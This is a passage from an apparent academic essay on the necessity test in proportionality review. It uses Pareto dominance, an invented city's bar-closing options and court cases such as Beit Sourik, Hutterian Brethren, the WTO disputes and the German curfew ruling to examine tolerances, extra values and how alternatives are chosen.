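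Such cases are common because a milder measure usually has some drawback, such as covering fewer people or containing an exemption that somebody will abuse. In *Proportionality*, Möller (2012) calls the usual wording of the necessity test simplistic because less restrictive policies often have some disadvantage. One of his examples is the British policy of dismissing gay soldiers, which the European Court of Human Rights reviewed in *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom*. The policy was supposed to prevent tensions between gay and straight soldiers that would harm morale and fighting power, and the court considered a code of conduct as a milder alternative. Möller doubts that a code would have worked equally well, since dismissal prevents such tensions by leaving no openly gay soldiers in the army. If he is right, the dismissals would pass a strict necessity test.

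Dominance cannot settle these cases, because C prevents more violence and G is better for freedom. This would be equally true if G prevented 1 point of violence instead of 5.8. Someone who thinks 0.2 points are too few to matter is relying on the size of the difference, which the Pareto filter ignores.

Judges can loosen the necessity test so that G counts as equally effective, keep the test strict and compare C with G at the balancing stage, or weigh C only against doing nothing, without considering G.

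### Treating a small loss as no loss

Alexy takes the first course when he asks only that two means be "broadly speaking, equally suitable". To make this precise, let τ be the largest loss of effectiveness that a judge will disregard. A measure m then fails the necessity test if some available option x has a(x) ≥ a(m) − τ and r(x) > r(m). Setting τ = 0 gives the strict test. With τ = 0.2, C fails because G leaves more freedom and its effectiveness, 5.8, is within 0.2 of C's 6.

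Multi-objective optimization (the search for good options when several values count) uses a similar idea called *epsilon-dominance*. An option x epsilon-dominates y when x is at most ε worse than y on every value (xᵢ + ε ≥ yᵢ for all i). A frontier can contain thousands of options that barely differ, so an optimizer can use epsilon-dominance to keep a short list where, for every discarded option, some listed option is at most ε worse on any value. The loosened necessity test is more one-sided, since it allows a loss only to the aim and requires a gain for the right.

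A judge might allow a tolerance because nobody can detect a difference between two measures, or because she considers the difference unimportant. If she has no evidence that labels on puffed-rice sweets protect shoppers less well than a ban, she can treat the two as equally effective without deciding that some confusion among shoppers is unimportant.

But in the city we know that G prevents less violence, because there will be some fights in the exempted bars. Alexy's derivation of necessity requires the milder measure to serve the aim at least as well, and G does not. Treating 0.2 points as nothing means deciding that this much violence does not matter, at least when the freedom of bar owners is at stake. That decision is easy if 0.2 points means a few bruises a year, but hard if it means a death. The right tolerance therefore depends on how important the aim is, and a judge who chooses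 it is already weighing.

A tolerance also doesn't depend on how much freedom the alternative saves. A rule that prevented 5.8 points of violence and left 6.1 points of freedom would eliminate C just as G does, although it would give up 0.2 points of safety for only 0.1 points of freedom. Justice Goldberg's requirement that the alternative be significantly milder would solve this problem. Suppose a judge accepts a loss of up to 0.2 points of safety if people gain at least 1 point of freedom. Her rule is right in every case only if a point of freedom is worth at least 0.2 points of safety, so she has in effect set a minimum value for freedom.

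The tolerance also makes the suitability test stricter, because suitability is the necessity test with the baseline as the alternative. If a loss of 0.2 points is ignored, any measure that prevents 0.2 points of violence or less counts as no more effective than doing nothing. A neon ban that prevented 0.1 points would fail even if the council had no other option. Grimm and Alexy accept a slight contribution at the suitability stage, but with the tolerance that would no longer be enough.

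### How small concessions add up

"At least as effective" is transitive, but "roughly as effective" is not. Suppose the council can widen the exemption for bars step by step, first to bars with one violent incident on their record, then to bars with two, and so on. Each step exempts a few more bars and prevents 0.2 points less violence. With a tolerance of 0.2, each rule in the series eliminates the stricter one before it. The first step takes the city from C to G, and after nine more it prevents only 4 points of violence, no more than lighting and patrols achieve. After thirty steps from C, it prevents none. Each step loses no more than 0.2 points, but epsilon-dominance limits the total loss after n steps only to n times ε.

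The order of the comparisons matters too. Suppose three rules prevent 6, 5.8 and 5.6 points of violence, and the rules that prevent less leave more freedom. If the middle rule eliminates the strictest one, and the mildest then eliminates the middle one, only the mildest is left. But if the mildest rule eliminates the middle one first, the strictest survives as well, because the mildest prevents 0.4 points less violence and the allowed difference is only 0.2. Ordinary dominance is transitive, so the order of the comparisons doesn't affect which rules survive.

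Optimizers avoid the problem by checking each discarded option against the list they finally keep. A court could similarly measure every loss from the level of protection that the legislature originally chose. This works well within a single case but is harder across several, because the legislature replaces the law it lost and the next claimant attacks the replacement. Thirty lawsuits in a row are unlikely, but a cautious drafting committee could quickly go a long way down the series, discarding each version because the next one is milder and almost as good.

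The strict test lets the council set the level of protection, whereas repeated use of a tolerance always lowers that level in favor of the right.

### Balancing inside the necessity test

Bilchitz goes further than Alexy and gives up equal effectiveness altogether. Besides the worry that strict necessity condemns too many laws, he has the opposite worry, that it protects rights too weakly, since it may be hard to show that any alternative achieves the aim *equally* well. He adds that vague talk of equal effectiveness invites courts to be strict when they wish to save a measure and flexible when they wish to strike it down. His "moderate interpretation" of necessity has four components:

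1. *Possibility.* The court identifies the feasible alternatives and states its criteria of feasibility. Overhead cable cars may be a physically possible way of moving people around a city and still be too expensive and complex to count.
2. *Instrumentality.* The court keeps the alternatives that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner", a phrase he takes from the Supreme Court of Canada.
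3. *Impact.* The court estimates how far the measure and each remaining alternative affect the right. It needs some account of what the right protects, because some restrictions go to the heart of a right and others touch only its edges.
4. *Comparativity.* The court compares the options and judges whether the government's measure is the best, considering both the aim and the right.

Balancing begins with comparativity. If one measure achieves more of the aim and another restricts the right less, as with C and G, the judge has to decide whether the gain for the right makes up for the loss to the aim.

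The phrase "real and substantial" also allows a much larger loss of effectiveness than a small tolerance would. A tolerance limits how far an alternative may fall short of the measure, whereas Bilchitz's threshold sets a minimum that doesn't depend on what the measure achieves. If preventing 5 points of violence is substantial, G counts as an alternative to the night curfew (E) as well as to C, although the curfew prevents 3.2 points more. A judge who rejects the curfew at this stage must first decide that 7 points of freedom matter more than 3.2 points of safety.

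Bilchitz concludes that nobody can remove balancing from the necessity test. This seems to follow only if one already accepts his second component. The strict condition excludes any alternative that involves a loss to the aim, so there is never a loss to balance. Bilchitz replies that laws and policies do not allow exact measurement, so a judge can only find that two measures are more or less equally effective. He is right, but that finding is still a judgment about effects. A doctor can believe that two drugs work about equally well without considering how much a cure is worth. She starts weighing only when she knows that one drug cures fewer patients and prescribes it anyway because its side effects are milder.

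His version also restricts legislatures more than the strict necessity test does, though he criticizes that test for restricting them. Five of the invented city's seven measures pass the strict test, but only one could pass, unless there were a tie, if a court had to be satisfied that a measure was the best of all the feasible ones. Bilchitz softens this by letting courts find for the government when the evidence is finely balanced and the government knows more about the matter.

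He keeps necessity separate from the final stage of the proportionality test, where, he says, the judge makes a "non-comparative" judgment about whether the benefits of the measure outweigh the harm to the right. He uses an example from Grimm, a law that allows the police to shoot someone dead if this is the only way to protect property. The law is necessary because no milder means would protect the property, so a judge can reject it only by deciding the relative importance of life and property.

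### The fence at Beit Sourik

In 2004, Israel's Supreme Court reviewed orders to seize land for a stretch of the separation fence near Jerusalem. The parties' arguments appear in Versa's *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel*, an English text of the judgment. The villagers said the fence would disrupt the lives of 35,000 people, separate villages from tens of thousands of trees and block the roads to Ramallah. The military commander disputed how severe the harm would be and said he had tried to minimize it.

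The villagers proposed another route, closer to Israel. The commander answered that the fence had to control the surrounding terrain and leave a zone in which soldiers could pursue attackers before they entered Israel. According to Bilchitz, the judges accepted that the villagers' route would provide less security, so the commander's route passed the necessity test. They then found it disproportionate at the balancing stage. The Israeli human rights organization HaMoked (2004) reports that the court voided thirty of the forty disputed kilometers.

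The court based its proportionality test on international humanitarian law and Israeli administrative law, but it asked the usual questions in the usual order. The judges could accept the commander's judgment that his route was safer and still hold that the extra security was too small to justify the extra harm.

This was an advantage because the experts disagreed. The Council for Peace and Security, a society that included high-ranking reserve officers, argued that a fence close to Palestinian homes would expose patrols to attack and increase friction at the gates. If the Council was right, a fence farther from the villages would be both safer and milder. It would then dominate the commander's route, and the court could have struck his route down on necessity alone. Judges are badly placed to decide which generals are right, and here they did not have to, because they could reject most of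 the route even if the commander was right.

Bilchitz thinks the court could have struck the route down as unnecessary, because the alternative gave only "a little less security" and greatly reduced the harm. The court would have reached the same result by the same comparison, but it would have called the route unnecessary even though it had found that no other route was as safe.

### The Hutterites' photographs

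Alberta required a photograph on every driver's license. Members of a Hutterite colony, a Christian community, believed that the Bible forbade them to have their photographs taken. They challenged the requirement and won in two lower courts, but lost in the Supreme Court of Canada in 2009 by four votes to three.

Bilchitz's "real and substantial" formula comes from Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin's majority judgment in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*. She held that an alternative need not satisfy the government's aim to exactly the same extent, and she warned against defining the aim so precisely that no alternative could meet it. But an exemption for the Hutterites failed as an alternative. According to the Asper Centre's page on the case, no less impairing measure was available because Alberta wanted a comprehensive database with photographs of all drivers. Once the judges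 had accepted that aim, any exemption defeated it, so the looser wording did not change the result.

The majority then had to decide the case by balancing. Ginn (2015) notes that it put significant emphasis on this step, which had been "hitherto largely-ignored", and that it arguably downplayed the harm to people whom a law affects only incidentally. In dissent, Justice Louis LeBel treated the last two stages of the test as closely connected. He thought that judges should ask how fully the government ought to achieve its goal, and that a milder alternative might be legitimate even if it did not fully achieve that goal.

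LeBel's question is a good one whichever stage it belongs to. With an exemption, Alberta would still have photographs of almost all its drivers. The benefit of refusing the exemption is therefore only the security that the Hutterites' photographs would add, which is much less than the security of the whole licensing system. If a judge weighs the whole system against one colony's religious freedom, the colony can hardly win, however little its photographs contribute.

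### What balancing compares a measure with

The same mistake is possible in the invented city. Suppose a judge could say how many points of freedom one point of prevented violence is worth. The table shows how high that number must be to justify C, depending on which option she compares C with.

| C compared with | Extra violence prevented | Extra freedom lost | A point of prevented violence must be worth at least |
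|---|---|---|---|
| A: no new rule | 6 | 4 | 0.67 points of freedom |
| B: lighting and patrols | 2 | 3 | 1.5 points of freedom |
| G: as C, with bars of good record exempt | 0.2 | 2 | 10 points of freedom |

A judge who values a point of prevented violence at 2 points of freedom would uphold C if she compared it only with the baseline, because it prevents 6 points of violence, worth 12 points of freedom, and only 4 points of freedom are lost. She would reject C if she compared it with G, because C prevents only 0.2 points more violence, worth 0.4 points of freedom, and loses 2 more points of freedom. Any judge whose figure lies between 0.67 and 10 would also uphold C in the first comparison and reject it in the second. No real judge has such a figure, but she can still see that G prevents 5.8 of the 6 points of violence without closing the well-run bars, and that closing them gains very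 little.

This is why it is dangerous to combine a strict necessity test with Bilchitz's description of the final stage as non-comparative. At the necessity stage, the judge ignores G because it is slightly less effective. At the balancing stage, she ignores it because she considers only the costs and benefits of C, so nobody has to explain why the well-run bars must close.

Courts still need to weigh a measure against the baseline when there is no alternative worth considering, as in Grimm's shooting example. This approach also spares judges from comparing policies that parliament never enacted, which some people will regard as the legislature's job. But a court that includes G in the balancing does not have to choose the best option. It can limit itself to striking down C when C's extra burden is clearly out of proportion to its extra gain, and leave the council free to choose G, lighting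 and patrols, or some new rule.

Möller prefers to deal with less effective alternatives at the balancing stage, as German courts do, because he finds that structure clearer. But he thinks the choice of stage matters less than comparing all the possible policies. He would therefore ask whether the British army could justify dismissing gay soldiers when a code of conduct would have solved part of the problem. Grimm cares more about the choice of stage and warns that Canadian judges risk "self-deception" when they make value judgments under a heading that seems neutral.

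Of the three responses, only strict necessity followed by a comparison with the alternatives keeps filtering separate from weighing while still taking G into account. Under this approach, a measure that fails the necessity test fails however much importance one attaches to the aim, while a measure like C fails because a judge has openly decided that a little more safety does not justify losing so much freedom. A tolerance is harmless when it covers only differences that nobody can detect and the court measures it from the legislature's original choice, but a larger tolerance amounts to balancing.

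The drawback is that the filter decides fewer cases. Barak, who wrote the Beit Sourik judgment, later stopped regarding necessity as the heart of the proportionality test, according to Bilchitz, and called balancing the most important part. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the filter but distrusts balancing. Jochen von Bernstorff, for example, wants to keep suitability and necessity but replace case-by-case balancing with fixed rules for particular types of case. If necessity is strict, those rules would have to settle how much safety a city may give up when regulating its bars, or an army when routing its fence. Bilchitz doubts that anyone could write them without balancing first.

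## More than two values, and burdens that move between people

The comparisons so far have covered two values, the violence the council's options prevent and the freedom they leave. Real measures also cost public money and affect people who have no part in the dispute. Alexy limits the necessity test to cases where the choice of means affects no third principle. If the milder means harms a third principle, he writes, Pareto-optimality can no longer decide the case, and balancing becomes necessary.

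This follows from the definition of dominance. If t(x) is the degree to which option x serves a third value, the condition for necessity becomes:

*A measure m is necessary if and only if no available option x has a(x) ≥ a(m), r(x) > r(m) and t(x) ≥ t(m).*

Each further value adds a condition for the alternative to meet, so adding values can make a measure pass this step but can never make it fail.

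Pirker (2013) goes further in *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review*, claiming that judges cannot apply the necessity test once a third value is at issue, such as the technical and administrative costs of an alternative. This claim is too strong. If closing only the bars in the violent streets were also cheaper than closing all of them, a judge could reject citywide closing without weighing anything. She has to balance only when the alternative is better for the right and worse for the third value.

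### Adding public money to the city's scores

Suppose the council also scores how much public money each option leaves, again from 0 to 10.

| Option | Violence prevented | Freedom kept | Money kept | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no new rule | 0 | 10 | 10 | none |
| B: lighting and patrols | 4 | 9 | 3 | none |
| C: early closing in violent streets | 6 | 6 | 5 | none |
| D: early closing citywide | 6 | 4 | 8 | none |
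| E: night curfew | 9 | 1 | 4 | none |
| F: ban on neon signs | 0 | 8 | 9 | A |
| G: as C, with bars of good record exempt | 5.8 | 8 | 2 | none |
| H: as G, with the same number of exemptions drawn by lot | 5 | 8 | 2 | G |

Citywide closing (D) is cheap to enforce because every bar closes at the same hour. If the rule covers only the violent streets (C), the council has to draw boundaries, hear objections and send officers to check which bars are covered. C leaves 2 more points of freedom than D but 3 fewer points of money, so it no longer dominates D. Six of the eight options are now on the frontier.

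D looked wasteful in the earlier table only because the table left out money, the value D serves best. Developers can make the same mistake when they train language models on scores that omit something people care about. Only the baseline still dominates the neon ban (F). Lighting and patrols no longer do, because they cost more than the ban.

A judge who reviews D must now balance, and it matters what she compares D with. C and D prevent the same amount of violence, so the council cannot defend D against C on grounds of safety. It has to argue that saving 3 points of money justifies taking 2 points of freedom from bar owners. Comparing D only with doing nothing would hide this trade-off, just as it hid how little the city gains by closing the well-run bars.

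Counting money as a further value does not make an unsuitable measure suitable, because Alexy's definition of suitability ignores benefits outside the stated aim. At the necessity step, he lets a third value count whether or not the state had it in mind. The difference is defensible, because a measure that reaches the necessity step advances its aim to some extent, and replacing it may harm other people.

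### When the milder measure costs more

If the condition t(x) ≥ t(m) is applied strictly, the state has an easy defense, because most alternatives cost a little more than the measure it chose. Even in the puffed-rice case, checking labels might take one more inspector than enforcing a ban. The labeling duty would then not dominate the ban if public money is counted.

The German curfew decision protects the general public from greater burdens. Taxpayers presumably belong to that public, so on a literal reading one extra euro of cost to them would rule out the alternative. This does limited harm in Germany, because the case then goes to balancing, where one euro carries almost no weight.

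Judges in trade disputes use a looser condition. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, allows a state to keep an otherwise forbidden trade restriction if it is "necessary" for certain aims, such as protecting health. Many trade lawyers believed that a decision on Korean beef, adopted in 2001, turned this into a cost-benefit test. *The meaning of 'necessary' in GATT Article XX and GATS Article XIV* (Regan, 2007) argues that the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, has stated such a test but has never applied it. It has also said in every case that a state may choose its own level of protection, and it has decided the cases on that principle. Regan considers the test logically inconsistent with this principle. If a state may choose how much protection it wants, judges cannot strike down its law on the ground that the protection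 isn't worth the lost trade.

On Regan's account, the judges look for a less restrictive alternative and treat the cost of enforcement as a separate value. Once the state has made an initial case for its measure, the complaining country has to propose a plausible alternative. The state must then show that the alternative would not reach its level of protection, would not restrict trade less, or would involve "excessive administrative/enforcement costs". The alternative has to match what the measure achieves or what the state says it wants to achieve, whichever is lower, so a state cannot reject an alternative for falling short of an aim that its own measure does not meet.

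Pirker describes a similar division of the burden of proof as balanced. It seems particularly fair for costs, because a government knows its own budget better than a foreign exporter does.

The word "excessive" makes the test looser than the Pareto filter, because an alternative that costs the state slightly more can still defeat the measure. Judges therefore tolerate some extra public spending. As with a tolerance for lost effectiveness, someone has to decide how much to allow, and a sensible answer depends on how much trade the alternative would free. The same question arises under the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which counts only alternatives that are reasonably available in view of their "technical and economic feasibility". Judges can hardly avoid weighing trade against the cost of enforcement, even if Regan is right that they do not weigh it against the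 level of protection.

The difficulty is clearer in the dispute over Brazil's 2000 ban on imports of retreaded tires. Bown and Trachtman (2009), in *Brazil – Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*, explain the environmental argument that retreading a used Brazilian tire delays the day it becomes waste that can harm health and the environment. Imported retreads take business away from Brazilian retreaders. A subsidy for retreading Brazil's own tires could achieve the environmental goal as fully as the ban without shutting out imports. But somebody has to pay for a subsidy, and Bown and Trachtman accept that it might not count as reasonably available. The subsidy is as good as the ban for the environment, better for trade and worse for the budget, so it does not dominate the ban.

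According to Bown and Trachtman, the Appellate Body discarded alternatives in this case whenever they seemed costly, without comparing the costs with the benefits. They find the case law incoherent. From the standpoint of global welfare, they would prefer judges to compare each measure with its alternatives on the value of the goal, the contribution to it, the cost of the measure and the cost to trading partners. They concede important arguments for a more modest test, including the judges' limited expertise.

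Judges who apply the Pareto filter are right to discard an alternative that costs more, but doing so shows only that the filter cannot decide the case. If Regan is right, WTO judges do not balance afterwards, so a state wins on necessity once it shows that the alternatives are too expensive, however much its measure harms trade. Judges who do not balance therefore have more reason to require that the extra cost be large.

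### How the filter weakens as values are added

We can calculate the effect of adding values in a simple case. Suppose n options have independent random scores on d values, with no ties. Let M(n, d) be the expected number of options on the frontier. With one value, only the best option is on the frontier, so M(n, 1) = 1.

To find M(n, d) for more values, rank the options from best to worst on the first value. No option can dominate one that ranks above it. The option in place k is therefore on the frontier exactly when none of the k − 1 options above it dominates it on the remaining d − 1 values. Because the scores are independent, the ranking reveals nothing about those other values. Among the first k options, we should expect M(k, d − 1) to be undominated on them, and the option in place k is as likely as any other to be one of these. Its chance is M(k, d − 1)/k, and adding up the chances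 for all the places gives

M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n.

If 100 options are ranked randomly and independently on two values, the expected number that survive the Pareto filter is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5. The expected number for three values can then be calculated from the results for two, and so on.

| Number of values | Expected on the frontier, out of 100 options | Expected on the frontier, out of 1,000 options |
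|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 14 | 29 |
| 4 | 28 | 76 |
| 5 | 44 | 157 |

With ten values, about 94 of 100 options survive on average. Computer scientists have studied this average for decades, and *Lower Bounds for the Average and Smoothed Number of Pareto Optima* (2011) cites a 1978 paper on it by Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson.

In a lawsuit, a state defending a measure therefore gains by naming more values, while the claimant gains by naming more alternatives. A random measure has a 5 percent chance of surviving a comparison with 99 others on two values and a 44 percent chance on five. With 1,000 options instead of 100, the chance of surviving on five values falls to about 16 percent.

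The options in real disputes are not random, and how many survive depends heavily on whether the values agree or conflict. If all the values rank the options in the same order, only one option survives, however many values there are. If instead every option has the same total score, a gain on one value always means a loss on another. Every option is then on the frontier, because an option that dominated another would have a higher total. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) uses samples of this kind as an extreme test for programs that compute the frontier, and notes that most options still survive when the conflict is strong but not perfect.

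If the eight options in the invented city had random scores, on average about 2.7 of them would be on the frontier with two values and 4.5 with three. The actual numbers are five and six, mainly because the measures that prevent more violence tend to leave less freedom and less money. Courts mostly see conflicts of this kind, since a measure that served every value would seldom lead to a lawsuit.

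### Principles and persons

Economists usually apply Pareto-optimality to people, so that an arrangement is optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Alexy applies it to principles, and a measure can be milder for a principle but worse for some of the people the principle protects.

Suppose a city has 100 bars, 20 of them on violent streets, and all normally close at 2 a.m. The council can make every bar close at midnight, or it can make the 20 bars on violent streets close at 10 p.m. and leave the others' hours unchanged. Assume the two rules prevent the same amount of violence and cost the same.

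| Opening hours lost per night | All bars close at midnight | Bars in violent streets close at 10 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 80 bars in quiet districts | 2 | 0 |
| Each of the 20 bars in violent streets | 2 | 4 |
| All bars together | 200 | 80 |

If we score freedom as a single value, by total hours lost, the second rule dominates the citywide rule, and a court should strike down the citywide rule as unnecessary. If we score each owner's freedom separately, neither rule dominates, because the 20 owners in the violent streets do better under the citywide rule.

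A single score for freedom therefore depends on a judgment about how to combine different people's interests. Adding up the hours treats every lost hour as equally important, but the last two hours may decide whether a bar survives. A judge who focused on the worst-off owner would call the citywide rule milder, since nobody loses more than two hours under it.

Scores for the public aim can hide the same problem. If early closing in the violent streets sends drinkers to a quiet district, total violence may be the same as under the citywide rule while different people get hurt. Pirker describes theories that treat the public interest as the combined preferences of a majority, and reports the objection that they sacrifice a minority without examining the merits of its claims.

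Courts mostly compare principles. In the puffed-rice case, the judges asked whether labels protected consumers as well as a ban, although a shopper who never reads labels was better off under the ban. Trade judges look at how much a measure restricts trade as a whole. Korea required shops to sell imported beef separately from domestic beef to stop traders from passing foreign beef off as Korean. Regan notes that the Appellate Body complained that this put "all, or the great bulk" of the costs of preventing fraud on foreign beef. Inspecting butchers and fining the dishonest ones would restrict imports less but shift some of the costs to Korean butchers and taxpayers. If an alternative had to leave every person at least as well off, inspections and fines would not qualify, because those butchers and taxpayers would be worse off.

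The German formula comes closer to comparing persons because it protects third parties. If the owner of a bar in a quiet district challenged the citywide rule, the 20 owners in the violent streets would be third parties, and the alternative would cost each of them two more hours. On a literal reading, the alternative therefore fails and the court must go on to balancing. If the judges instead follow Alexy and treat the owners' freedom as one principle, the citywide rule is already unconstitutional at the necessity step. The literal reading seems better here, because otherwise the judges would impose a heavier burden on 20 owners without asking whether it is fair.

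But the necessity test becomes useless if the third-party condition covers every loss to every person. Scoring each person separately makes each person's interests a separate value, and with ten people whose interests were independent, about 94 of 100 random options would survive the test. In a city of thousands, almost every measure would benefit someone who would lose something under the alternative. The condition is workable only if judges limit it to burdens of some weight or to burdens that the law itself imposes, and either limit requires a judgment about which losses matter.

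Comparing principles can also conceal that a policy uses a person as a means, which is worse than an unfair distribution. Pirker cites Mattias Kumm's argument that some rights prevail over policy in such cases, as when the state sacrifices one life to save many. If we treat the right to life as one value and score it by the number of survivors, killing one person to save five is the milder option. It is not milder if we compare the effects on each person, because the person who dies is worse off.

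Neither kind of dominance detects unequal treatment as such. In 2002, after a ruling under the rules of the South American trade bloc MERCOSUR, Brazil exempted retreaded tires from Uruguay, Paraguay and Argentina from its import ban. The exemption made trade freer overall and let producers in the three countries sell to Brazil again. European producers, who had supplied 65 to 75 percent of Brazil's imports in the years before the ban, remained shut out. The Appellate Body accepted the ban as necessary but ruled against Brazil for applying it in an arbitrary and discriminatory way. The European producers had a good complaint even though the exemption made them no worse off.

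## Defining the aim, listing the alternatives and estimating their effects

Every comparison so far has relied on a description of the aim, a list of options and an estimate of each option's effects, none of which the Pareto filter supplies. They were given in the example of the invented city, but in a lawsuit the parties dispute them, and the judge's rulings on those disputes often decide the case.

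### How narrowly to describe the aim

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament allowed the Home Secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. British suspects stayed free. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight votes to one.

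Julian Rivers uses the case to show that the result of the necessity test depends on how the aim is defined. If the aim is to protect the public from terrorism, there are many alternatives to detention, such as surveillance, electronic tags and limits on whom a suspect may meet. But if the aim is to protect the public by detaining foreign suspects, there are none, because no other measure detains them. A government that may include its chosen means in its aim will therefore always pass the test.

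The council could defend citywide closing (D) in the same way. Closing bars early only in the violent streets (C) prevents as much violence, so D is unnecessary if the aim is to prevent violence. If the council instead says its aim is to prevent violence by closing every bar early, C no longer serves the aim as well as D, although neither rule has changed.

Barak, whom Bilchitz quotes, observes that milder means become harder to find as a court describes the purpose more concretely. He advises courts to use the purpose the law designates, but Bilchitz replies that judges usually have to construct that purpose. They can also define it too broadly. If the council's aim were simply to save lives, safer road crossings would count as an alternative to early closing, and a court could strike down a rule about bars because the city had neglected its crossings.

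It seems best to define the aim as the harm the state wants to prevent, without mentioning the method. This does not settle every case. Alberta, for example, wanted photographs of all its drivers. Completeness may be a real advantage in a database, or requiring it may only be another way of refusing exemptions.

Rivers also argues that detention which adds nothing to security fails the suitability test as well as the necessity test. Whether this follows depends on the baseline. Detaining a dangerous person surely protects the public better than ignoring him. But the police could already watch suspects, as they did with British ones, and if watching the foreign suspects would have kept the public just as safe, detaining them added nothing to the protection the state could already provide.

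### Testing the aim against the law's design

A court does not have to accept the aim the government declares. The British law allowed detainees to leave for any country that would take them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to be free.

In *Militant Judicial Review*, Valentini (2026) thinks that courts too often skip this check, and calls the result proportionality's "blind spot". She imagines a law that is supposed to ensure media pluralism but sets its thresholds to exclude a single critical broadcaster. A judge who takes the aim as given will weigh a small regulatory burden against more diverse media and uphold the law, without counting the harm to public debate. A careful judge might find that the law fails the suitability step, since silencing a critic seems likely to make the media less diverse. But Valentini complains that courts hurry past the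 early steps to reach balancing.

She contrasts this with an April 2026 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Hungary had presented a 2021 law as action against paedophile offenders. The law restricted content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity other than the sex assigned at birth, but not comparable heterosexual content. The judges found that the state could protect minors adequately without such discrimination. A rule against all harmful content would dominate Hungary's law, because it would protect children just as well without singling anyone out.

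Hungary could have avoided this conclusion by narrowing its aim to shielding children from any portrayal of homosexuality, since only a discriminatory rule would achieve that. But the judges also rejected the law's premise that such content inherently harms minors, finding it incompatible with the EU's founding values. They could not have reached that finding by comparing alternatives.

### Which alternatives count

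The necessity test compares a measure with the available alternatives, and Bilchitz takes "available" to mean practically feasible. Logical possibility would be too broad a standard, because a challenger could then propose that people fly to work without aircraft. Physical possibility is also too broad, as his example of cable cars above a city shows.

Feasibility is vague, however. If an alternative counts as infeasible whenever it would cause mass protests, a hostile majority can prevent a state from accommodating a minority merely by threatening to protest. If it counts as infeasible whenever the budget does not cover it, a government can rule out alternatives by not funding them.

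The South African Constitutional Court faced the second problem in 1995, in a case about whipping as a sentence for juvenile offenders. The state argued that it lacked the staff and buildings for other punishments. According to Bilchitz, Justice Langa accepted that options in the statute book may not reflect practical realities, but thought it important for the state to provide resources to uphold the constitution's values. The judges then discussed community service and correctional supervision, and held the whippings unconstitutional.

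An alternative can count even if the state is not yet equipped to carry it out. Hypothetical measures have to count to some extent, because otherwise a state could make any law pass the necessity test by never trying anything else.

Which alternatives are available also depends on who is acting. People who challenged Germany's night curfew of 2021 argued that the authorities should first have enforced the existing rules. The Federal Constitutional Court answered that the Länder, the German states, enforce those rules in their own right, and that the federal parliament has no power to remedy their failures. Better enforcement was therefore available to Germany as a whole but not to the parliament that passed the curfew. The court was right about the division of powers, but it hardly matters to somebody confined at home which level of government could have spared them. A court that reasons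 this way should at least check that the division of powers is not being used as an excuse.

### Who must prove that an alternative works

Nobody can list every feasible measure, and searching for them takes time and money, so it matters who has to search. Justice Goldberg of the Israeli Supreme Court left the search to the challenger. Bilchitz objects that judges can then avoid the question of alternatives unless somebody brings them convincing evidence.

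The Supreme Court of Canada requires a "reasonable basis" for the judgment that a measure is necessary. It has acknowledged that decisions about limiting rights rest on a mix of conjecture, fragmentary knowledge and general experience. The legal scholar Sujit Choudhry, whom Bilchitz cites, adds that better evidence is unlikely without a large policy experiment.

Bilchitz warns against keeping a strict test and then quietly lowering the evidence needed to meet it, because that makes it unclear what the evidence has to prove. He would have both parties present their leading alternatives. The court would examine any claim that an alternative is infeasible and give reasons for its finding. He would also give more weight to each party's evidence on matters it knows best. This fits the two scores in the necessity test, because a city's police know more about how much violence a midnight closing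 rule would prevent, while bar owners know more about what it would cost them.

### Forecasts and deference

Judging whether two measures are equally effective usually requires a forecast, since at least one of them has not been tried in the same conditions. In the German pandemic case, the Federal Constitutional Court required a challenger's alternative to be clearly as effective as the measure "in every respect". Parliament's leeway in comparing the effects of the two shrinks as the interference becomes more severe and grows as the subject becomes more complex.

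The judges considered several alternatives to the limits on private meetings, which the same law imposed alongside the curfew. Vaccination could not replace the limits, because only 6.9 percent of the population had received both doses when the law took effect. Masks and distancing rules would have restricted people less, but there was no reliable evidence that they reduced infections as much as not meeting at all. Limits that applied only in public places would not have prevented infections at home. Applying the limits to areas smaller than a city or district would have restricted fewer people, but the court thought it would have been less effective. Stricter workplace rules would have shifted the burden to third parties.

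The judges accepted that checks on private meetings at night were an equally suitable alternative to the curfew. But officers would have had to enter people's homes all over Germany, so the checks were no milder.

The judges said that when an interference is serious, uncertainty about the facts should not simply count against the people whose rights it affects. But if parliament is protecting important interests and reliable knowledge is scarce, they ask only whether its forecast was tenable. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organization, notes that this approach was not new but has a much stronger effect in a pandemic, when many things seem justifiable.

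In *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, the legal theorist Borowski uses three levels of judicial review, which Alexy also adopts. Under intensive review, any error invalidates the decision. Under plausibility review, the decision stands if it is plausible, and under evidential review it stands unless it is evidently wrong. A lenient court therefore upholds some wrong decisions. Borowski thinks this makes sense only if the facts or values are uncertain and there is a reason to defer, such as parliament's democratic legitimacy. He adds that a hurried vote by a handful of members deserves less deference than the result of a thorough debate.

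Borowski is writing about balancing, but the same distinction applies to necessity. When the German judges upheld the curfew, they found only that parliament could tenably believe that no milder measure would have worked as well. Bilchitz complains that deference allows courts to pretend that a measure is necessary because parliament thinks it is. A court that states its finding as Borowski does avoids this pretence, although the distinction may matter little to the people who had to stay at home.

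Bilchitz's other complaint, that courts lack clear criteria for when to defer, is harder to answer. For the review of other courts' judgments, Borowski proposes evidential review when the interference with a right is light, plausibility review when it is medium and intensive review when it is severe. On that scale, the curfew would have received intensive review, because the judges called the interference serious. They reviewed it more leniently because so much was uncertain and so many lives were at stake. But states impose their most severe restrictions in emergencies, when reliable knowledge is most limited, so this exception could cover most of the cases in which strict review matters. The judges left open whether they would demand better data in a prolonged pandemic. They should, because a state that has had a year to study a measure has less excuse for relying on uncertain estimates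 of its effects.

### Dominance as a probability

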